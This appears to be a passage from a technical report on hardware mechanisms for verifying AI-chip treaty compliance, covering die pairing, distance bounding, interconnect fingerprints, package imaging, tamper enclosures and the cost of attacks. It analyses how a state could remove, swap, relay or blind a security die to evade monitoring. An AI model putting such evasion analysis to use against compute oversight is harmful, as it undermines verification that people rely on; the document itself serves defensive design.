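Most of the start-up procedure already exists in the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF for authenticating computer components. Version 1.4.0, set out in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), was the first to support post-quantum algorithms for both authentication and key exchange, according to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*. That matters here because a large quantum computer could break the key exchange in step 5. The SPDM documents became an international standard in February 2026, when ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

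*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) describes two ways for components to authenticate each other. In the older method, which the SPDM standard now discourages, one component challenges the other and then answers a challenge in return. Since version 1.2.0, the standard has advised authenticating both components while they set up an encrypted session, as in the protocol above.

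SPDM components usually identify themselves with certificates. If the compute die checked only that a certificate came from the right manufacturer, it would accept a genuine security die from any package, which is the weakness Parno found in TPMs. The comparison with the fuses removes this weakness, but the accelerator's designers would have to add it themselves.

The messages also need a route between the dies. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for such links, and its version 2.0 added a system for managing all the dies in a package. Das Sharma, in *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, lists chiplet security among the system's functions but says the system is optional. One element in the package coordinates the others and serves as the root of trust for management, so a treaty designer would have to decide whose die contained it.

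UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) places SPDM in each die's management unit, alongside secure start-up and firmware checks. UCIe 3.0 followed in August 2025, and BTW Media still described it as the latest version a year later, but products lag behind the standard. AMD (2026), for example, lists some of its Versal chips as supporting UCIe 1.1, which predates the management system. A designer could build pairing from published specifications, but could not assume that an off-the-shelf die already supported them.

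### Running the five attacks

Suppose the state replaces die 4117 with a counterfeit that lacks its private key. If the counterfeit presents its own public key, the hash does not match and the compute die stops. If it instead presents 4117's public key, which anyone can copy from the register, the hash matches, but the counterfeit cannot sign the compute die's fresh random number. Even without pairing, the counterfeit would fail the inspector's next challenge. Pairing also keeps the accelerator from starting in the meantime, provided that the compute die enforces the check.

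The compute die cannot distinguish a counterfeit that has 4117's extracted key from the original, because the counterfeit can give the right public key, sign the random number and derive the session key. Pairing only limits the stolen key to one compute die. The inspector could also require the compute die to countersign every report, which would prevent the state from forging reports on an ordinary computer with 4117's key alone. But the counterfeit could still send the compute die a false report to countersign. To catch that, the compute die would have to keep its own count of operations, and the inspector would then have to trust the part that the security die was supposed to monitor.

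Pairing works best against a transplant, in which the genuine security die is moved next to a different die. The security die then receives an unfamiliar public key and refuses to sign because the key's hash is wrong. This check runs inside the die that inspectors have audited, and it fails only if the state also has *k*₁, since any circuit with that key can impersonate the original compute die. The state could wire the transplanted die back to its old partner so that start-up succeeds, but the die would then again receive measurements from the accelerator it was meant to monitor.

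Pairing does not stop a relay of the whole package, because both genuine dies stay together in the back room and still authenticate each other. It does make it harder for the state to find an accelerator for the declared rack, because one stripped of its security die should no longer start. The state would need older models or accelerators made outside the scheme.

If the state silences the security die, start-up never finishes and the compute die should stop. The tags and counter protect only partly against blinding. Altering a measurement on its way from the compute die invalidates its tag, and blocking one leaves a gap in the counter, so the security die can report either. But the tags do not cover power or network signals from outside the package, and they show only that the compute die sent a measurement, not that the measurement is accurate.

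### Who made the compute die?

Pairing is almost useless to the inspector against a state that designed the compute die. The state could give that die a hidden mode that skips the pairing check, so the accelerator would keep running with a counterfeit or silenced security die. The compute die could also send false measurements with valid tags, so blinding would require no physical tampering. If the state had kept a way to learn *k*₁, transplants would work as well.

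Pairing is much more useful against a state that buys accelerators from abroad, because that state would have to alter finished silicon or find a mistake in someone else's design to defeat it. The buyer, in turn, worries that a foreign manufacturer has hidden something in both dies.

Auditing only the circuit that performs the check would not be enough, because a bypass could be anywhere else in the compute die. An outside examiner might check the whole die without giving its design to the inspectors. *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* (Edwards, 2021) describes such a proposal by Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida. Independent "provers" would receive the manufacturer's layout in confidence, thin the back of a sample die, photograph its circuits and compare the images with the layout. The process took about 30 hours at the time, and Tehranipoor hoped to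 cut it to 10.

That would suit random samples, and the comparison should reveal an extra transistor or wire. But Edwards also notes that malicious changes that weaken key generation have proved extremely difficult to detect, even with full physical analysis. Such a change in the compute die could reveal *k*₁ to the state.

### Timing a relay

A relay adds delay because the signals have further to travel. On a circuit board they travel roughly 15 cm per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). If the genuine die is 15 cm from where it should be, the relay adds about 2 nanoseconds, one for the challenge and one for the answer. A die in a back room 30 metres away adds about 400 nanoseconds.

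Timing the signature would not reveal this. Tashdid and colleagues compare schemes for authenticating dies and list 1 to 10 milliseconds for one that uses post-quantum algorithms. If a signature took 1 millisecond, a 1 per cent variation would be 10,000 nanoseconds, enough to hide the delay from a relay 750 metres away. A mid-sized signature in ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum methods in SPDM 1.4, is about 3,300 bytes long and would take 33,000 nanoseconds to send over the simplest management link in UCIe 2.0.

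The dies therefore have to finish the slow cryptography first and then time a separate, very simple exchange. Cryptographers call this distance bounding. One version works as follows:

1. Both dies use the session key and fresh random numbers to calculate two secret strings, *X* and *Y*, each 64 bits long.
2. The compute die sends one random bit. The security die immediately returns the next bit of *X* if it received a 0, or of *Y* if it received a 1.
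3. They repeat this for all 64 positions. The compute die accepts only if every answer is right and arrives in time.

The security die only has to choose between two stored bits, which takes very little time. An attacker with a distant die cannot wait for each challenge to reach it, but can guess the challenge and ask the die in advance. Half the time the guess is right and the attacker has the correct answer. Otherwise the attacker has to guess the answer, and is right half of those times. The chance of passing one round is therefore

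½ + ½ × ½ = ¾,

and the chance of passing all 64 is (¾)⁶⁴, about 1 in 100 million. None of this stops a counterfeit with an extracted key, which can calculate *X* and *Y* for itself.

Measuring 2 nanoseconds reliably is hard. A single bit takes 1.25 nanoseconds on UCIe 2.0's simplest management link, so the exchange would probably need its own wires. The answering circuit also has to be fast, because if it normally takes 5 nanoseconds, an attacker who can make it run in 3 can offset the 2 nanoseconds that a 15 cm relay adds.

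The time limit has to be tight as well. StorageNewsletter (2025) reports that UCIe 3.0 lets a management link run up to 100 mm, a distance a signal travels and returns in about 1.3 nanoseconds. A limit loose enough for every package the standard allows would leave an attacker several centimetres to work with. Measuring each package's delay at assembly and recording it in fuses would leave much less.

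The timing check also depends on who controls the clock. The compute die can time the security die next to it, which would expose the security die if someone had moved it elsewhere in the server and wired it back in. But if the state relays responses from a whole package hidden elsewhere, the inspector cannot trust the clock in the accelerator in the rack. The inspector would need a trusted timer beside the rack, because delays over the internet vary by far more than 400 nanoseconds. This timer could expose a package hidden 30 metres away, but it would have trouble with one in the next slot. Timing limits how far away the die can be and does not show which accelerator the die is monitoring.

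### Making the accelerator depend on the security die

Pairing protects against disabling the security die only if the compute die cannot work without it. If the check ends in a single yes or no that decides whether the compute die starts, an attacker might flip that result by briefly disturbing the power supply, without having to break the cryptography behind it.

The security die could instead supply something the compute die needs. Edwards describes a proposal by Tehranipoor in which dies stay locked until they verify their surroundings, and a security module provides the code that fully activates the package. Designers could also encrypt the accelerator's firmware, the basic software it needs to run, and have the security die release the decryption key only after a successful pairing.

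The objection to withholding firmware is that a single leak would defeat it, because all accelerators of one model would normally run the same firmware. A state that wanted to use 10,000 accelerators without their security dies could copy the firmware from one that still worked properly, or buy it from somebody at the manufacturer, and load it onto all 10,000. Releasing a new version would not help, because the old one would still run. An overt adversary could even obtain the firmware years before leaving the agreement.

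Giving each die a different unlocking code only partly solves this. Dies of one model have identical circuits, so they all need the same internal value, *L*. The manufacturer could issue each die its own code, *U* = *L* ⊕ *R*, where *R* is a random value specific to that die and ⊕ is a way of combining bits that the die can undo. But each die then recovers *L*, so anyone who reads *L* inside one die knows it for all of them. The attacker would still have to do the physical work of getting *L* onto the right internal wires of every other die, but would not have to discover *L* again.

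The compute die could also reject any firmware that the security die had not tagged with the current session key. A leaked copy of the firmware would then be useless by itself. However, the protection would rely on a check instead of a withheld secret, and the attacker could try to bypass that check in each compute die.

An interlock makes the bypass harder. If the compute die accepts only data tagged with the session key, the security die has to take part continuously, and a copied key works only until the next start-up, when the key changes. The attacker would have to defeat the tag check on the accelerator's main data path or imitate the security die at full speed. The designers would need to add circuits that can check data at very high rates without slowing the accelerator down.

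States might not accept this degree of dependence. A fault in the security die would disable an expensive accelerator, and a rival who found a way to stop the security dies could shut down the whole fleet. A government worried about sabotage might accept pairing only if it affects the reports alone and cannot stop the accelerator.

### Published schemes

Several research groups have proposed ways for the dies in a package to check or restrain one another. They differ most in which part has to be trustworthy. (An FPGA is a reprogrammable chip that engineers use for prototypes, and an ASIC is a chip made for one purpose.)

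*2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) puts the security functions in an active interposer, where monitors check every request to shared memory and block anything that a stored rule does not allow. A 2026 paper with the same title (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues) reviews this work and later extensions of it. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) has one trusted die check all the others at start-up, while AuthenTree, by the same researchers, divides that job among several dies. *Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic and colleagues, 2025) presents iTrustlet, which combines a PUF with encryption to confirm that nobody has altered or replaced a die.

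| Scheme | What has to be trustworthy | Reported overhead | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5D Root of Trust, 2020 (Nabeel and colleagues) | The interposer, its maker, the assembler and the people with physical access to the system | One extra clock cycle for some data checks | Hardware simulation |
| 2.5D Root of Trust, 2026 (Williams and colleagues) | The interposer and its maker | About 4% average loss of performance | Review of the group's earlier design studies |
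| SAFE-SiP (Tashdid and colleagues) | One die made by the company that designs the package | 1.15–7.92% more circuit area; 2.11–34.08% more power | Synthesised design, no fabricated chip |
| AuthenTree (Tashdid and colleagues) | Enough of that company's dies, and die signatures that nobody can copy | 0.48–2.02% more area; 0.13–1.83% more power | Simulation, synthesis and FPGA |
| iTrustlet (Ewert and colleagues) | A conventional root of trust | 0.49% more area and 1.2% more power for an ASIC; 1.24% and 1.84% for an FPGA | FPGA and ASIC implementations |

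SAFE-SiP comes closest to pairing. After a first successful check, the package stores a hash for each die in write-once memory. At later start-ups, it compares new hashes with the stored ones and disables any die that does not match. But the scheme does not make the other dies verify the trusted one, so it would not stop a transplant.

Tashdid and colleagues also do not explain how their scheme can check a die's output against a stored hash and still prevent replay. They mix fresh random numbers into each die's output so that an attacker cannot replay it, but a hash of that output should then not match one stored years earlier. If the hash did always match, an attacker could record and replay it. The pairing protocol above avoids both problems by storing the hash of a public key, which never changes, and requiring a new signature each time.

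AuthenTree has several dies vote on each check, so it doesn't rely on any single die, and it uses a fresh random number each time. The voting would help a treaty if rival states supplied the dies, but the votes are not independent in an accelerator where one company supplies them all. When reporting the delay, Tashdid and colleagues treat authentication as a one-time event, whereas a treaty would need the check at every start-up.

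The 2.5D Root of Trust identifies each die by the interposer port it is attached to, so a malicious die cannot use its neighbour's identity. But a counterfeit soldered into the security die's position would get the security die's identity. Nabeel and colleagues did not try to prevent this, since they assume a trusted assembler and exclude physical attacks by the system's users.

Putting the pairing check in an active interposer would still have advantages. An attacker could not replace the interposer without lifting every die off it. Williams and colleagues note that factories typically make active interposers with older processes, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, which makes using a fully trusted domestic factory realistic. They also warn that a separate security die may be compromised and can assess the system only from the information that reaches it. But a treaty would need an interposer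 that both sides trusted, and the silicon bridges in CoWoS-L packages do not form one continuous layer that could police everything.

Chip area does not look like the main obstacle. AuthenTree's added circuit covers about 7,000 square micrometres, or roughly 0.0014 per cent of the compute die in MediaTek's test package. That circuit only calculates hashes, and signatures need more logic. In one comparison, a post-quantum scheme used 44 times as many of an FPGA's basic logic units as AuthenTree did. Even a circuit hundreds of times larger than AuthenTree's would take up less than 1 per cent of a large compute die.

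The percentages in the table are a poor guide to which scheme has the lowest overhead. SAFE-SiP and AuthenTree use the same five test designs and the same 14-nanometre component library, yet each design is about 3.7 times larger in the SAFE-SiP paper. SAFE-SiP's 34 per cent power figure is for the processor that uses the least power, so any given addition is a larger percentage of its total.

The security evaluations are a more serious limitation. To test AuthenTree against tampering, for instance, Tashdid and colleagues flipped bits in a die's signature and confirmed that the hash changed, as it would with any sound hash function. The test does not show whether somebody holding the package could skip the comparison, read a key while the die was using it or solder in a replacement. To find out, a designer would need to have a laboratory attack finished, paired packages.

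## What would reveal that a die had been swapped?

A counterfeit die with an extracted key can pass every cryptographic check, so the inspector needs physical evidence of a swap. Electrical measurements inside the package look most promising, since researchers have used them to tell apart packages of the same model. Images and sealed enclosures could help too. But nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on a package with a swapped die.

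### Signal delays between dies

Two wires of the same design never carry a signal in exactly the same time, partly because the transistors at their ends differ slightly. In *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb (2022) used these differences as a physical unclonable function (PUF), the principle some chips use to rebuild a secret key. They measured 288 of the 17,280 wires between two neighbouring dies in a Xilinx FPGA that has three dies on a silicon interposer.

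The measurement of one wire runs as follows:

1. The sending die repeatedly transmits a known pattern of 0s and 1s.
2. Each time the signal should change from 0 to 1, the receiving die samples the wire after a set interval. It counts how often it still reads a 0.
3. The receiving die changes the interval in steps of about 14.3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and repeats the count.
4. The wire's delay is the interval at which half the readings would be wrong. This usually falls between two steps, so the researchers estimate it.

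In one example, the share of wrong readings fell from 87 to 48 to 12 per cent over three neighbouring steps, which gave a delay of 668 picoseconds.

Raw delays make a poor fingerprint, because they also depend on the clock that times them and tend to rise and fall together as conditions change. Deric and Holcomb therefore grouped the wires into 144 pairs and subtracted one delay from the other:

(wire A − clock) − (wire B − clock) = wire A − wire B.

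The fingerprint is a list of 144 differences, each between two measurements, so anything that affects both measurements equally cancels out. The distance between two readings of the fingerprint is the sum of the absolute changes in all 144 differences.

One test used 100 readings from each of 20 FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. In 10,000 random comparisons, two readings of the same device differed by a total of 68.3 picoseconds on average and 124.0 at most. In another 10,000, readings of two different devices differed by 847.7 picoseconds on average and by at least 686.1.

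Any threshold between 124 and 686 picoseconds would have sorted all these comparisons correctly. Deric and Holcomb fitted a normal curve to each set and chose 150.3 picoseconds, where the curves give the same chance, 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴, of rejecting the right device as of accepting a wrong one.

This error rate is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. Twenty devices make only 190 pairs, and 10,000 comparisons without a mistake can't establish an error rate much below 1 in several thousand. The same-device data also fit a normal curve badly in the upper tail, which matters most for false alarms. If the curve is centred on the measured average, the threshold and error rate imply a standard deviation of about 8 picoseconds. The largest same-device difference, 124.0 picoseconds, is then almost 7 standard deviations above the average. A normal curve would produce such a value about once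 in 300 billion comparisons, but it occurred in a set of 10,000. False alarms would probably be much more common than the calculation implies, although the gap between 124 and 686 is still very wide.

### Would a new die change the fingerprint?

Deric and Holcomb argue that swapping a die would change the fingerprint, but their evidence comes from comparing intact devices. Two FPGAs differ in every component, including both dies, the interposer and the joints. A state that replaced only the security die would leave the compute die and the interposer in place, so the fingerprint might change by less than 848 picoseconds.

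The researchers found that transistors supply far more of the variation than the interposer's wires do. They measured the wires again using signals that fell from 1 to 0 instead of rising, which use the same wires but different transistors. If the wires supplied most of the variation, the two fingerprints should have been closely related, but their correlation was only 0.054, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Sending signals through the same wires in the opposite direction gave a correlation of 0.045. Keeping the same wires and transistors but rerouting the clock gave 0.869.

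That favours detection, because a die's sending transistors leave the package with it. The tests don't separate the effect of the sending transistors from that of the receiving ones, but rough arithmetic suggests this may not matter much. If the contributions are independent, the total difference grows with the square root of the share of the variance that changes. Replacing a sending die that supplied half the variance would change the fingerprint by about 848 × √0.5, or 600 picoseconds. Replacing one that supplied only a tenth would still change it by about 270 picoseconds, well above the threshold of 150.3. A typical swap would go unnoticed only if the sending die supplied less than about 3 per cent of the variance.

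So it is reasonable to extend the result to die swapping, at least for this FPGA. The same result implies that the method is less sensitive to a new interposer that carries the original dies.

Heat is a bigger practical problem. Deric and Holcomb warmed an FPGA by about 25 °C by switching on tens of thousands of power-wasting circuits. The wires slowed by 24.6 picoseconds on average, but the most sensitive slowed about twice as much as the least sensitive, so subtracting one from another didn't cancel the whole effect. Without a correction, readings of one device at very different temperatures looked almost as far apart as readings of two devices. Deric and Holcomb then measured how strongly each wire responded to heat and corrected for it, which removed most of the error. They also held half the wires at 1 and half at 0 between measurements to see whether ageing would affect the two groups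 differently, and found little or no effect. Years of heating and cooling in an accelerator would be a harsher test.

An attacker could try to imitate the fingerprint with a counterfeit whose delays are adjustable. The attacker would need to know the original's delays and match them to within picoseconds on most of the wires. Deric and Holcomb think this would be daunting as long as only the receiving die holds those values, but they decline to say what a well-equipped adversary could do.

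### Who takes the reading?

Deric and Holcomb assume that the receiving die, which takes the reading, is trustworthy and holds the reference. If the security die is the receiver and the state replaces it, the counterfeit can report a match.

The method works much better against a transplant. The genuine security die would still store the fingerprint of its original compute die, so it would detect that the signals now came from a different one. Unlike pairing, this check would work even if the state had copied the compute die's secret key.

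The compute die could instead measure the security die to detect a counterfeit, unless the suspected state designed the compute die. A die from another supplier, such as the base die of a memory stack, might take the measurements if it had suitable wires to the security die.

The inspector could instead hold the reference and compare the readings. But the 144 differences stay nearly constant, so a counterfeit programmed with them could send them back with a little false noise added. They would therefore have to stay secret from the state, unlike public keys. The state might also object to encrypted measurements leaving its data centre.

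The reference reading also has to come from a genuine package. In MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), a US patent granted in June, the first reading becomes the baseline for all later ones. If an assembly plant fitted a counterfeit before that reading, the counterfeit would pass every later check.

Delay measurements might also reveal an attempt to blind the die by tapping or altering its wires. Deric and Holcomb estimate that a fine probe would add about 4 per cent to a wire's delay, though they did not test one. On a typical wire, that is about 27 picoseconds. Added to the usual 68, it would leave the total well below the 150.3-picosecond threshold they use for whole devices. A separate check on each pair should detect the probe easily, since repeat readings of one pair differ by only about 0.5 picoseconds. They also say that detecting probing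 may need a test that is sensitive to a few wires. A laser can read signals without touching the wire. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) tested two kinds of delay sensor against that attack and discusses the limits of such sensors.

### A fingerprint in the interposer

Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, put the fingerprint in the interposer. Two signals race along neighbouring routes, and a circuit at the end records which arrives first. Each race gives one bit. The interposer combines a few hundred stable bits and hashes them into a 256-bit digest, *R*. When the package is new, each die contributes a secret identity, and the interposer stores

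*G* = *H*(identity, secret signature, *R*, label).

At later checks, the die and the interposer jointly calculate whether the die's secrets and *R* still produce *G*, using a cryptographic method that hides each side's secrets from the other.

This would expose a genuine die moved to a different interposer, because the new interposer would have a different *R* and no matching *G*. It is much less effective against a counterfeit with extracted secrets. All the delay circuits are in the interposer, and the dies only start and end the races, so replacing a die need not change *R*. If *R* stays the same, a counterfeit with the original's identity and secret signature produces the right *G*.

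The design also checks the interposer itself for tampering. It measures how much it must speed up one of two matched routes before that route's signal arrives first, then compares the result with those from other pairs. A hidden circuit that slows one route should make its pair stand out from the others, so the check needs no outside reference.

The evidence for InterPUF is thin. Tashdid and colleagues simulated five chips and had not built a prototype, even on an FPGA. On average, 46 per cent of the bits differed between two chips, close to the ideal of 50. Repeat readings of a bit agreed 98.2 per cent of the time, but the bits are hashed, so a single wrong one changes the whole digest. If that figure applied to each of 256 bits independently, all of them would be right only about 1 time in 100. The design discards unstable bits and can store correction data, but the paper doesn't report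 how often the complete digest would be the same.

It also requires somebody to record the original fingerprint under trusted conditions. It needs an interposer that the owner can rewire electronically, which Tashdid and colleagues say is still mostly a research topic. An accelerator with fixed wiring or separate silicon bridges would need a different design.

### Sensing through the power supply

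All the dies in a package draw power through a connected network of wires, joints and capacitors. A die can use this network to examine its neighbours without exchanging signals with them. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) does this by measuring impedance, which is how strongly the supply voltage reacts to a changing current at each frequency.

The measuring die switches groups of small circuits on and off at a chosen frequency, so they draw a pulsing current. Sensors on the same die record how the voltage responds. Each sensor is a chain of delay elements, and a signal travels less far along the chain in one clock cycle when the voltage drops. Repeating this at many frequencies gives a profile, which the die compares with one recorded when the package was known to be sound. Physical changes nearby alter the profile even if the changed circuit is switched off.

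Monfared and colleagues ran four tests on an FPGA with three programmable dies:

- They told apart three different circuits on the neighbouring die, including an encryption circuit and a small neural network.
- They changed the number of interposer wires in use from 129 to 133.
- They moved the wiring of a circuit on the farthest die without changing what the circuit did.
- They added a hidden circuit that would leak the key of an encryption circuit next door.

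They report detecting the change in each case. Repeat measurements of the unaltered encryption circuit stayed within their limit.

Swapping the die ought to show up clearly, because a new die, fresh solder and new underfill are a much bigger change than four extra wires. But Monfared and colleagues made all the changes they tested by reprogramming the FPGA, without swapping a die or physically altering the interposer. Their tests also don't show how much a profile would drift over years of use.

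Their statistical test also makes false alarms easy. For two sets of readings with averages *m*₁ and *m*₂, standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *n* readings in each, it calculates

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n* + *s*₂²/*n*).

The two sets count as different if *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5. With 500 readings in each set and equal standard deviations, the averages need to differ by only 0.28 of a standard deviation. The test is therefore very sensitive to tampering, but a slight change in temperature could also shift the averages that much. An inspector would need a limit based on how much untampered packages vary in service.

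Like the delay method, this one assumes that the measuring die is genuine. Monfared and colleagues suggest a protocol that could partly remove that assumption. For each check, the verifier would choose a random combination of switching circuits, sensors and frequencies, and compare the result with a reference recorded earlier. A counterfeit that had intercepted earlier responses would have none stored for a new combination, and its own sensors would give different readings from the original's.

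The state could prepare by collecting answers from the genuine die before removing it. Deric and Holcomb warn that attackers have done this to other PUFs that accept many different challenges, training a model on the known answers until it could predict the rest. The die would therefore have to answer only the inspector, and the inspector would need a large secret stock of references for each package. None of the four tests included an attack on the protocol.

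### Looking inside the package

Rework could leave visible traces. The new solder joints might be uneven or slightly out of line. The new underfill might contain bubbles or show a boundary where it meets the old resin. The replacement die could be tilted or a little thicker than the original, and removing the old one might have cracked the interposer.

Xi, Khan and colleagues, in *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, review the instruments that an inspector could use on a package with several dies.

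| Method | What it could reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic microscopy | Bubbles, cracks and separated layers, down to several micrometres | The package must sit in liquid; the finest detail is available only near the surface |
| Flat X-ray image | Cracks, gaps and misplaced parts | Too many layers overlap in the image |
| X-ray tomography | The package's internal structure in three dimensions | X-rays can corrupt memory |
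| Near-infrared spectroscopy | A different resin | Signals from mixed materials overlap |
| Mid-infrared spectroscopy | A different resin | Needs near-perfect contact with the surface or gives a noisy signal |
| Grinding and electron microscopy | The die's circuits, layer by layer | Destroys the package |

Acoustic microscopy looks well suited to finding bad underfill, because engineers already use it to find gaps and separated layers. Scanning a sample a few centimetres across takes minutes, but the inspector would also have to remove the accelerator from its server, take off the cooler and dry the package afterwards, which could easily take longer. A resolution of several micrometres is enough to show individual joints spaced 40 micrometres apart, but the high-frequency sound that gives this resolution doesn't penetrate far, and the joints lie underneath a die.

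X-ray tomography could show the shape and position of joints at greater depth. However, the X-rays could damage memory, and the security die would probably sit close to HBM stacks. Losing their data wouldn't matter in a switched-off accelerator, but lasting damage would, so an inspector would have to establish a safe dose before scanning accelerators that the owner expected to use again.

The infrared methods detect a change of material, so they work only if the attacker uses a different resin from the original. A state could buy the resin the packaging plant uses, or make it. But near-infrared instruments are cheap and come in portable versions, so inspectors could use them for a quick first check.

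Xi and colleagues give no detection rate for reworked packages, and none appears to have been published for AI accelerators. They also explain why a low false-alarm rate might be hard to achieve. Many methods need a known genuine sample for comparison, and even with one, it is difficult to tell tampering from noise or a slight difference in magnification. Under a treaty, monitors could image every package at the factory, which would give them better references than a commercial buyer usually has. They would still have to allow for cracks and other changes from ordinary use.

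Taking the package apart is the most reliable way to tell whether the die was swapped. Inspectors would learn more from cutting through the solder and resin around the die, where any rework would have been done, than from grinding down to its circuits, because grinding would not expose a counterfeit made from the published design.

### Enclosures

An enclosure is meant to detect an attacker breaking in, whereas imaging is used to find damage long after the attack. Petrie and Aarne describe a casing with a thin conductor running back and forth through its walls. A circuit inside measures the conductor's capacitance or resistance, which changes if somebody cuts or disturbs the conductor. Another design sends radio waves through the enclosed space and detects changes in how they return, but tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes.

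Because an attacker might not need to cut the wall, Petrie and Aarne suggest extra sensors for lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and rapid temperature changes, spread out so that each can raise the alarm by itself.

Once a sensor detects an attack, erasing the device key is enough against a covert state. For disabling the accelerator of an overt one, Petrie and Aarne list several options:

- Capacitors charged during normal operation could send a destructive surge into the chip. Engineers could add these to existing accelerators.
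- Antifuses are links that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. Thousands or millions of them, spread through the compute die, could leave it unable to run, but they have to be part of the original design.
- Nanothermite, a reactive material that burns very hot, could destroy critical parts of the chip. This is the most experimental option.

With each of these responses, a false alarm means losing an expensive accelerator. If 1 device in 1,000 triggered by mistake each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 a year. A cautious owner would want a high threshold for the response, which makes it easier for an attacker to avoid triggering it.

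Heat limits where the enclosure's wall can go. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. At that power, a wall between the chip and its cooler would make the chip 12 °C hotter for every 0.01 °C per watt of thermal resistance it added. Packages in TSMC's tests shed more heat without a lid, so manufacturers have a reason to remove layers between the chip and the cooler, where this wall would add one.

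Alternatively, the wall could enclose the cooler too, but heat would then have to cross the wall some other way. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a tool, with radio sensing to check that the foam's shape hasn't changed. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

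An enclosure around a tray or a whole rack would be easier to design than one around a single accelerator, but someone would need to open it more often. Suppose each accelerator has a 5 per cent chance of needing repair in a year. The chance of having to open an enclosure around 72 of them, the number in one of Nvidia's racks, would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or about 98 per cent. To open it less often, the owner could leave failed units inside and install spares in advance, at extra cost. An attacker who got through a large enclosure would also have access to every accelerator inside.

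Seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear materials would be simpler. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but they think it would be hard to defeat the seals across a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing.

### A die without power cannot react

If the enclosure has no battery, a state can unplug the accelerator, open the enclosure wall and work on the package for weeks. Without power, the security die cannot detect that the conductor in the wall has been broken, erase anything or send an alarm.

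A battery can keep the sensors running when the accelerator has no outside power. A common coin cell holds about 220 milliamp-hours, so sensors drawing 10 microamps would empty it in about two and a half years. The designers have to decide what happens to the die's key after that. If the key is kept in memory that needs constant power, it disappears, which is safe but would also disable accelerators that nobody has tampered with if they are left too long in a warehouse. If the key survives, an attacker can wait until the battery is empty and then open the package without the sensors detecting it.

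Destroying the accelerator also takes stored energy. Capacitors lose their charge after the power goes off, so they can deliver the destructive surge only for a limited time unless a battery keeps them charged. The die could trigger the surge as soon as the power failed, but then every power cut in the data centre would destroy working accelerators.

A PUF-based wall avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to respond at the moment of tampering. If somebody cuts the wall while the power is off, the die derives the wrong key from it at the next start-up and cannot sign. An attacker would have to restore the wall's electrical properties almost exactly, or capture the key while the device was running.

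Other designs cannot detect tampering while the power is off, so their first chance is the next start-up. A genuine die that has been moved to another package can then compare the delays or impedance around it with its stored reference. But after a substitution, the genuine die never starts again, and the counterfeit can be designed not to report a problem, so another die or the inspector must detect the swap. If a state openly removes the security die while the power is off, any alarm or destructive circuit controlled by that die will not operate.

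## How cheaply could the attack be repeated across a fleet?

Training a forbidden AI model takes thousands of accelerators, so a state planning to cheat would care more about the cost of altering each additional accelerator than the cost of the first. That additional cost is almost nothing if the attack relies on a shared key or a flaw in the security die's logic. If somebody has to work on every package by hand, a rough estimate at 2026 prices is tens of thousands of dollars for each accelerator that still works afterwards. A government could afford that, but if it were cheating covertly, it would probably have more trouble explaining the ruined packages and keeping the work secret.

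### How many accelerators would the state need?

Aarne and Petrie point out that the number of devices a state would need to compromise depends on its goal. Smuggling a powerful model out of the monitored system might take one. Running or fine-tuning a model against the rules would take a few, or more for large-scale use. Breaking limits on training would take many.

Petrie and Aarne describe two training runs that suggest what counts as a "large" fleet. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind today's best, so a state trying to match the best models would need more chips. A reasonable working figure is 10,000 altered accelerators, though 2,000 would already be a concern.

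### Which attacks become nearly free?

Petrie and Aarne say that once a state had found a flaw in the logic, it could exploit it across its whole fleet, but that exploiting a weakness in the hardware would require an organised process for working on one accelerator after another. How feasible it is to scale up a hardware attack depends, they say, on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes.

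The five attacks fall at different points between these extremes, and some move if the state gets lucky.

| Attack | Cost of each further accelerator | What could make it nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Physical work on the package, plus a replacement data path if there is an interlock | Nothing; somebody always has to take the die off |
| Disabling (die silenced) | Physical work, though less than removal | A flaw that lets software stop the die while the accelerator keeps running |
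| Disabling (die blinded) | Physical work on the signals the die measures | A hidden mode or firmware flaw that makes the compute die send false measurements |
| Substitution | One key extraction and one die replacement | A shared key or root secret, if the design has no interlock |
| Transplant | Removal of the die undamaged, then a second attachment on other hardware | Nothing |
| Relay | One accelerator without a working die, and one registered package kept elsewhere | Nothing; the forwarding software is free to copy, but the hardware is not |

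Of the five methods, substitution varies most in cost. It is the most expensive if the state has to extract a separate key from every die, and nearly free if one stolen secret works for all of them and there is no interlock.

The relay doesn't free any registered accelerators from monitoring, though it looks cheap because nobody has to tamper with a die. Each registered accelerator still has a genuine die reporting on it in the back room, so the state has to run the forbidden work on accelerators it obtained some other way.

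Attacks that are cheap to repeat are also easier to stop. If inspectors learn of a software flaw, one update might fix it on every genuine security die. The update would not remove a counterfeit die, which could falsely report that it had installed the update.

### A cost model for physical work

Suppose the state spends *F* developing its method and then alters accelerators until *k* of them work. Each attempt costs *c* in labour, materials and machine time, and succeeds with probability *y*, the yield. A failed attempt ruins a package worth *V*.

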